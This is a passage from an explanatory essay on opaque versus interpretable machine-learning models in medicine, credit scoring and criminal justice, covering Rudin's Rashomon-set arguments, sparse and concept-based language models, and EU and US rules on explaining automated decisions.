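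Even when a field produces feedback, somebody has to collect it. The hurricane center publishes its errors every year, including the targets it missed. Hospitals had no comparable routine for the sepsis model, though they needed it more than the forecasters did, because shortcuts and local differences can make a model less accurate at one hospital than at another, whereas the laws of physics are the same for every hurricane. Sánchez notes that Latin American hospitals usually import such tools without evaluating them locally. A search for studies from the region that compared clinicians with and without AI, or that checked a model already in use, found none that qualified.

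The harm a single mistake can do only partly explains how well opaque models have worked in use. A false alarm from the eye camera only sends the patient to a specialist, but a wrong hurricane forecast can lead to deaths, and forecasters still use an opaque model. They can use it because its forecast is one of several and they update it every six hours. In breast screening, a radiologist can look at the area the software has marked. A sepsis alarm is harder to check, particularly when seven out of eight are false, and staff get no alarm for most of the patients who need one.

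Measuring a model's accuracy helps only if the model predicts the right thing. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose audit Sánchez also reviews, examined a commercial program that helped choose patients for extra care. The program used spending on a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program ranked Black patients too low. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program had predicted spending accurately, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

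### Clinicians who rely on a model

Most medical models advise a clinician, who is supposed to catch their mistakes. Several experiments suggest that clinicians often miss them. In one that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real products make far fewer mistakes, and no patient depended on these readings, so the experiment probably exaggerates the danger in practice.

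A model can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Training may not solve the problem. In another experiment, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. There was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how much the course helped.

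Doctors can also make too little use of a good model. In a trial with 50 doctors and six written cases, those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why the doctors gained so little. Current models are much stronger, so the gap between model and doctors may now be larger.

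A trial that measures outcomes accounts for much of this. Any cancers that the Swedish radiologists overlooked because Transpara scored them low would appear among the interval cancers, and the trial ruled out a large increase in those.

A gradual loss of skill is harder to detect. In colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when software pointed them out, compared with 40.4% without it. But Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, measured how often experienced doctors at four Polish centers found adenomas *without* such software. The rate fell from 28.4% before the centers introduced the software to 22.4% afterward, across 1,443 procedures. The study covered only three months on either side of the change, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.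 Sánchez calls the finding an early signal, which seems right.

If the loss is real, it could bias trials as well as harm care. In trials that randomize individual patients, the same doctors often treat both groups. If using the software made those doctors worse at working unaided, the group without AI would have worse results than before the software arrived, and the software would look better than it is. Comparing that group's results with results from before the trial could reveal this, if someone had recorded them.

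## Interpretable models and what they cost in accuracy

London defends opaque medical models only where they are more accurate than interpretable ones. Cynthia Rudin thinks opaque models are rarely more accurate for high-stakes decisions, provided someone makes a serious attempt to build an interpretable one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she reported working on many applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding one that needed a fully opaque model. If her experience is typical, people seldom have to choose between accuracy and understanding.

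### An explained model is still opaque

Rudin first objects to the usual compromise, in which a company keeps its opaque model and attaches an explanation. If a simple explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. It can also match the model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model could reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS didn't use it. Her objection applies only to ProPublica's account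 of how COMPAS works, because scores that don't use race can still treat Black defendants unfairly.

Some of Rudin's other arguments are more practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but some may not know that the score omits it. The company that sells the score loses nothing when a mistake keeps someone in prison.

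COMPAS is an awkward example for a dispute about deep learning because experts designed it by hand and its opacity is the kind Burrell calls secrecy. Rudin thinks its documentation shows that people could follow the model if the company published it.

### Three rules that match COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, trained a readable alternative on records from Broward County, Florida. This is the whole model, and the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction:

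1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On people whose data was not used in training, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Angelino and colleagues also found that their lists were as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, so neither secrecy nor added complexity improved accuracy.

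Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but the algorithm can skip most of them. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.36, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 37% of all cases. Later rules can't undo those mistakes, so the algorithm discards every list that begins with those two rules. When the search ends, the algorithm has proved that no list made from the same candidate rules scores better than the best one it found. On the Florida data, the search took less than a minute.

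Readers can see what is objectionable in the resulting list. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man who has never committed an offence, but not for a woman of the same age and record. It also stops predicting an arrest for someone with three prior offences when they turn 24. COMPAS might treat people just as oddly, but outsiders could not find that out by reading it. Angelino and colleagues warn that their list is not causal and ignores the harm done by false positives and false negatives, so it can't be used by itself to set policy.

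The tie is also less impressive because both models misjudge about a third of the people they assess. It may mainly show that nobody can predict re-arrest well from records like these.

### Breiman's dilemma

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman argued that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors," a conflict between accuracy and simplicity that he called the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

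Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman judged simple models by the wrong examples, namely linear models and the trees produced by CART, an algorithm he had helped create in 1984. A linear model has to make risk rise or fall with age at a constant rate, but the risk of re-arrest falls with age and then levels off. CART chooses one split at a time and never checks whether a different first split would have led to a better tree. With XOR, for example, if all four input combinations are equally common, splitting on either input alone leaves each branch evenly divided between the two labels, so no first split looks useful, even though a two-level tree classifies every case correctly. Modern algorithms can search for the best whole tree, which computers in 1984 could not do.

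Bruce Hoadley, a contemporary of Breiman's who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had already reported a counterexample. He found that every scorecard using between 27 and 36 facts about a borrower did equally well on test data, and his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception. In 2018 Fair Isaac, by then called FICO, ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque credit model and explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on the data and one of them won a prize.

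Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data. Power engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem. These changes improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm.

Rudin chose all of these cases. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a broader finding by David Hand that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Supporters of either simple or complex models could quote that figure, since a loss of under 10% might still matter a great deal in a hospital.

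### The Rashomon set

Breiman also noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give incompatible accounts of a crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into a definition. Let F be a family of models, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, and let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data. If f* is the model in F with the lowest error, the Rashomon set is

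{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If L is the share of cases misclassified and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

Differences of that size are hard to detect. Suppose a model is wrong in 20% of cases in the long run, and a hospital tests it on 1,000 patients. The standard error of the measured rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the hospital tests two models on the same patients and their predictions differ for 100 of them, the standard error of the difference in error rates is a little smaller, about one point. The hospital still can't reliably tell which model is more accurate unless their error rates differ by about two points.

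Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a readable model. If models are pictured as points, with similar models close together, a large set may include everything within some distance of a complicated model. If a simpler model always lies within that distance, as is often the case for smooth curves, the set contains that model too. Semenova, Rudin and Parr can prove this only under assumptions about how well simple models approximate complicated ones. In practice, they suggest running several standard algorithms. If all of them perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

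### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets are likely to be large in medicine, lending and criminal justice because outcomes in these fields are noisy. For example, whether someone is arrested within two years depends partly on whether they find a job, which court records don't show.

The researchers prove that noise in the labels makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. They argue that this makes it easier for a complicated model to fit accidents of the training data, so it does worse on new cases, and that analysts who notice this during validation switch to a simpler family of models. In the simpler family, a larger fraction of the models perform nearly as well as the best one. The researchers found this larger fraction in 19 datasets and proved it for decision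 trees under certain assumptions. When they added noise to four real datasets, validation favoured shallower trees.

A short calculation shows another way that noise helps simple models. Suppose a complex model is wrong in 5% of cases and a simple one in 10%, and that chance then flips some of the labels:

| Share of labels flipped | Error of complex model | Error of simple model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
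| 0% | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 3 points |
| 40% | 41% | 42% | 1 point |

With 40% of labels flipped, a test on 1,000 cases would probably miss the difference.

Whether this matters depends on where the noise comes from. If the flips are chance events, the complex model's advantage really has shrunk to one point. If they are clerical errors, the complex model is still five points better at predicting what actually happened, but the bad labels make its advantage look smaller. Semenova and colleagues count both kinds as noise. Medical labels often contain clerical errors, such as the pneumonia labels that Mount Sinai's software assigned when a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

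### Choosing among equally good models

A large Rashomon set also causes a problem for readable models. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, stresses that models with the same test accuracy can process the data in substantially different ways. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, searched for good models across several families at once and found that a feature's importance could vary substantially between families. So when a lender publishes a readable model, the applicant learns why that model refused the loan, but an equally accurate model might have refused it for different reasons or approved it. In the hospital example, the prediction for 100 of every 1,000 patients depends on which of the two models is chosen.

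Even in a single model, a curve may not have a unique meaning, because different sets of curves can produce the same predictions, according to *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025). The lender can still publish the curves it uses, and an applicant can check the sum. That makes the decision easier to contest, but it does not show that the reasons are right.

### Recent comparisons on tables of data

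Rudin's 2025 paper limits the argument to noisy problems. The correct label for a photograph of a chair doesn't vary, so better models can keep approaching perfect accuracy, and deep networks easily outperform other models on images and language. Rudin writes that deep networks "haven't made a dent" in noisy problems, which mostly involve tabular data, because they can't do so.

That was easier to defend before tabular foundation models improved. These are networks, trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, that take a new table's labelled rows as input and predict the remaining rows without further training. In an October 2026 ranking of 41 methods on 142 datasets, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, they took all the top places:

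| Method | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,429 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 1,150 | 17.4% |
| Linear model | 908 | 29.0% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that an Elo rating measures how often a method wins, and that a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for each loss. Kumo-Tabular's lead over LightGBM means it wins about five times in six. The last column measures the size of the gap. On an average dataset, the best of the 41 methods had 17.4% less error than LightGBM. These figures suggest that Kumo-Tabular has very roughly a tenth less error than LightGBM, which would raise an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.91.

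The only readable methods in that ranking are linear models, which Rudin agrees are often too simple. The explainable boosting machine is a fairer candidate. It is a version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used on pneumonia, with a graph for each feature and for some pairs of features. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine had an average AUC of 0.9080 on 24 real datasets, compared with 0.9094 for LightGBM. More compact readable models did somewhat worse. On a collection of regression problems, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that the explainable boosting machine ranked above XGBoost, another method based on boosted trees, but still trailed other opaque models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared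 sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification.

Across these results, a good readable model is about as accurate as boosted trees, and the newest opaque models are somewhat more accurate than both. On tables, readable models are therefore probably less accurate than the best opaque ones now, but often only slightly. The gap may be smaller still on very noisy data. TabAbax's developers removed unpredictable tables from its training data, and they warn that it may do less well on noisy, weakly predictable problems, which they say are common in real datasets. Rudin's strongest claims are about such problems, and the ranking does not separate them from the rest.

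Rudin proposed that regulators ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would make sellers of opaque models report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This looks more workable, because a ban requires someone to decide how large a gap in accuracy still counts as "equally well". A gap of one percentage point is undetectable in a test on 1,000 people, but in a screening programme for 100,000 it means 1,000 more wrong results.

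Some designers use hybrid models, in which a few rules decide the clear cases and an opaque model handles the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes one that predicts no re-arrest for anyone aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, applies two more rules, and passes everyone else to a random forest. The researchers found that some demographic groups were much more likely than others to get a decision from the opaque part. Designers could greatly reduce this difference with little loss of accuracy, but they would have to measure it first.

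### Concepts and prototypes

Some medical problems fall between Rudin's two categories. One is predicting from a mammogram whether a woman will develop cancer in the next five years, where the input is an image but the outcome depends partly on chance. This randomness should limit how much a complicated model can gain over a simple one, but a short list of rules needs meaningful inputs, and a mammogram supplies only pixels. One solution is to have a deep network produce meaningful inputs from the pixels and a simple formula combine them.

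A concept bottleneck model, as Madsen and colleagues describe it, applies two functions in a row. The first is a deep network that turns an image into scores for concepts that people have named and labelled, and the second predicts the outcome from those scores alone. If the second function is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the scores. For example, an X-ray model might score "fluid around the lung" at 0.9 and "enlarged heart" at 0.2, with weights of 2 and 1, for a total of 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0. A doctor who sees no fluid can set that score to zero and recalculate.

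Training a concept bottleneck requires people to label the concepts as well as the outcomes. A prototype network needs no list of concepts, because it learns to compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. In Rudin's example, the network labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from.

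Both designs make the final sum readable, but a deep network still produces the numbers that go into it. The X-ray model could give "fluid" a high score because of a hospital's marker on the film, if films from that hospital often showed fluid. Two patches of feathers might count as similar because of patterns too faint for people to see, like those Ilyas and colleagues found. A doctor looking at the X-ray could catch a false report of fluid, but couldn't tell whether the network had reached a correct one by a shortcut.

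### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a model's whole computation readable. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

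The researchers then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each of 20 simple tasks while everything else stayed frozen at its average activation. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models with the same loss. Removing one of them while leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance on its task.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it. The model does this with nine connections. An early layer has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which makes the model output the matching closing mark.

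In another task, the model must close a list with the right number of brackets, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is strong evidence of understanding, because the explanation led the researchers to a fault that they could then confirm.

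Gao and colleagues at OpenAI call weight-sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Working out each circuit by hand took them about a day, even though they had picked tasks that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some hope of speeding this up, since it found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had a meaning by themselves, far more than in ordinary models. Gao's team also has early results from linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, layer by layer, so that the sparse model can serve as a readable stand-in, though this would again raise the question of whether the stand-in is faithful to the ordinary model.

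### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs was able to build a much larger model by making only one part of it readable. Its language model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and learned to fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. Madsen and colleagues placed a layer of named concepts between the model's last transformer layer and the table that scores each possible word.

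They first needed the names. Starting from millions of documents, they extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. They then trained another model to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. In Steerling, each concept has a direction in the final layer, and the model's state is a sum of these directions plus a remainder for whatever the named concepts miss. Since a word's score is a weighted sum of that state, it splits exactly into parts:

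score of a word = contributions of named concepts + contribution of the remainder

Suppose the word "refused" has a score of 3.0 in a loan letter. Of that, 2.1 might come from "missed payments", 0.4 from "formal correspondence" and 0.5 from the remainder. These are the actual terms of the calculation, unlike the output of SHAP or LIME. Deleting "missed payments" would lower the score by exactly 2.1 if everything else stayed the same.

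Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant across that range. By their measures, larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

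The scaling comparison is better evidence of how much accuracy a concept layer loses, because Steerling also differs from its benchmark rivals in training method and amount of computing. It suggests that the loss is acceptable, though nobody has tested this at the size of today's best models. A 10% gap still matters, since Steerling could average as low as 54 on a set of tests where the other models average 60. Guide Labs also sells the approach and designed the measures of interpretability, so an outside evaluation would be valuable.

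The named concepts explain only the last step of Steerling's computation. An ordinary transformer still computes how active "missed payments" should be, and nobody can read how it does so. It might activate the concept because the application lists three missed payments, or because the applicant's surname is common among people who missed payments in the training data, and the exact sum would be the same either way.

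The concept layer's position may also limit what it can reveal. Anthropic's researchers found intermediate results such as "spider" in the middle layers of Claude models, while the last layers mostly represented the next word. If Steerling works similarly, a concept that was decisive in the middle layers could have faded before the concept layer, leaving mainly concepts related to the answer's wording.

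Steerling has a second tool that partly makes up for this. Training constantly hid words from the model, so it learned to treat a hidden word as missing information. Its developers can hide the surname and measure how the output changes without giving the model an unnatural input, as LIME does when it greys out patches. This could show that the surname mattered, but not how. A bank could run a similar test on an opaque model by replacing the surname with another, so here Steerling is just more convenient than validation. Its advantage is larger when nobody has thought of a cue to test, because an unexpected concept in the sum, such as a nationality, would suggest one.

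## What European and American law requires

Rudin proposed banning opaque models from some decisions where a readable one does equally well. None of the main European or American rules on credit and medical software imposes such a ban. Some entitle people to an explanation of a decision, and others require evidence that the model works.

### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must still let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles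 them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Many lenders buy their scores from another company, which could leave it unclear who made the decision. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in the earlier SCHUFA case that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

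The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) then settled what "meaningful information" must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. It claimed that a trade secret protected the rest.

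The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet this requirement, and a company must explain the calculation however complex it is. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

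A lender therefore can't comply by publishing its network's weights, from which the applicant would learn nothing. The ruling doesn't require an interpretable model, but a lender that chooses an opaque one has to find another way to learn how the model used the applicant's data. The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is plausible but false.

CK's ability to check the explanation is more limited. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's recommendations. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep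 its general rule denying access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

This is a sensible compromise, since a court's expert can test a model in ways that few applicants could. But it depends on someone pursuing the case. The CJEU ruled more than five years after an Austrian court found in CK's favour, and the Vienna court then had to apply the ruling.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing a person's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

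*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its "deployer" to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organization that uses the system, such as a lender. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what circumstances could make it less accurate. They must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a system doesn't have to include a built-in explanation tool.

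How much more Article 13 requires depends on what it means to interpret an output. If a lender knows that 60 of every 100 applicants with a certain score default, it can interpret that score without following the network's computation. A recital in the Act's introduction, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, suggests a stricter standard. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, it calls for designs that let deployers "understand how the AI system works". This could still mean understanding the system in general rather than tracing each decision.

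The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. This is a reasonable aim, but in one experiment, doctors who had completed a course on AI still reasoned less accurately after a language model gave them wrong suggestions.

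Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late:

| | Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | Annex I products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
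| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must significantly affect them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person used the system's output. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from BEUC, a European consumer organization that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

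It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the July amendment did not postpone it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed other rules, including those for classifying systems.

The amended Article 111 exempts systems that were in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless someone later makes significant changes to their design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Read literally, this exempts a bank's existing credit model from the whole Act, including Article 86, except for the bans on certain practices. That exemption could last for years after 2027. A court might decide that it covers only the postponed requirements, but an applicant refused in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

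### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before deep learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and "you failed to reach our minimum score" does not qualify as one. The official commentary on the regulation says the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

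Under the commentary, a lender using a scoring system can choose the reasons in several ways. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. This is easy with a points table, which lists points for each factor. A deep network does not assign points this way, so the lender needs a second procedure to estimate each factor's contribution.

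The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, lenders remained responsible even when another company supplied the model. A second CFPB circular (2023) said that lenders may not pick reasons from the checklist on the bureau's sample form if those reasons don't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

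The CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists multiple guidance documents on AI-based credit refusals among the withdrawals, which also included the 2023 circular. The bureau no longer endorses its published interpretation of the Act for complex models, but the Act itself still applies. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) suggests that lenders document how their policies follow the underlying law, and notes that state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue. A lender that gives inaccurate reasons therefore still takes a legal risk, though the risk from the bureau is lower.

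### One refusal under both systems

Suppose a lender's deep network estimates the same risks as the two-fact model in the earlier Shapley value example, and the lender automatically refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. It would refuse an applicant with high debt and a missed payment, whose predicted risk is 60%.

In the United States, the lender could send a notice giving "amount of debt" and "missed payment" as the principal reasons. SHAP would be an acceptable way to choose them, because it correctly shows, with scores of 15 and 20 points, that both facts contributed to the refusal. But with hundreds of correlated inputs, two explanation methods might produce different reasons. The law does not forbid either method, but the lender is responsible if the notice omits a principal reason or includes a factor that hardly mattered.

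In the EU, those two phrases would probably not be enough, since the applicant is also entitled to know how the lender used the data. The lender could rerun the network, changing one fact at a time, and report that the risk would have been 20% with low debt or 10% without the missed payment, so either change would have led to approval. This after-the-fact explanation comes close to what the CJEU suggested, and it is true because the lender has run the network on those exact inputs. The SHAP scores alone would not give the applicant this information.

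The difference matters most when a model behaves strangely. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that debt can have the same attribution score in two models even though more debt raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other. An American notice listing "amount of debt" could be lawful for both models. An explanation of how the result would vary with debt would distinguish the models, and might reveal a fault the lender should fix.

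This kind of explanation can still mislead by leaving things out. Suppose the network also uses the applicant's postcode, and a different postcode would have led to approval. Under the CJEU's ruling, the lender must make clear that it used the postcode. But the court did not specify which variations a lender has to report, so the lender might describe only the effects of debt and missed payments. The GDPR gives regulators access to all the information they need for their work, so a regulator investigating a complaint could find the omission by running the network with other postcodes.

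If a loan officer makes the final decision, the lender's duty under American law stays the same. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR may no longer apply, because the decision is not solely automated, although a lender can't avoid it by having someone approve the network's output without considering the case. If the officer really does decide, the applicant would have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, which may not yet apply. The GDPR's protection is therefore weakest where a person uses an opaque model as one source of advice, as many organizations say they do.

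A lender with a short points table would find it much easier to comply with both systems. It could read the reasons directly from the applicant's points and show a regulator the same sum. Neither system requires such a table, but lenders should weigh the work of validating explanations for a deep network against any gain in accuracy.

### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI systems. A 2016 law excludes some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets that law. To be excluded, the software must work with medical information, must not analyse images or signals from diagnostic equipment, and must support a healthcare professional's decision. According to the statutory text quoted by Hooper Lundy, the professional must also be able to "independently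 review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

This last condition is the closest American medical law comes to requiring an explanation, though it is only a condition for avoiding regulation. Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends stating the software's purpose, its inputs, the patients it is for, and, in plain language, how its developers built and validated the algorithm. The makers of an opaque network could supply all of this, but a doctor who knows that the network did well on 50,000 past patients still does not know why it recommends a drug for a particular patient. It should therefore be hard for such a network to meet the condition, although Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance does not address AI specifically.

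According to Covington, the FDA may not consider independent review of a software recommendation possible when the decision is time-critical. The agency has not defined "time-critical", but a sepsis alarm seems a likely example because staff have to act on it quickly.

Software that doesn't qualify for the exclusion is a medical device, and so is any network that analyzes scans, however interpretable it is. For devices that need its permission, the FDA looks for evidence that they are safe and effective, rather than a computation people can understand. It authorized the diabetic eye disease system IDx-DR after a trial in which the software had to meet targets for sensitivity and specificity. Many other devices reach the market after their makers show they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which can require much less evidence than the trials London wants.

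A company selling software that advises doctors from patients' records can therefore sometimes choose between letting doctors review the reasons for the software's advice and submitting evidence to the FDA. The first option relies heavily on the doctor, because a program's advice could come with clear reasons and still be wrong in a way that looks sensible, as in the earlier example of heart disease. If the program met the conditions for exclusion, the FDA would not have checked its accuracy before doctors began using it.
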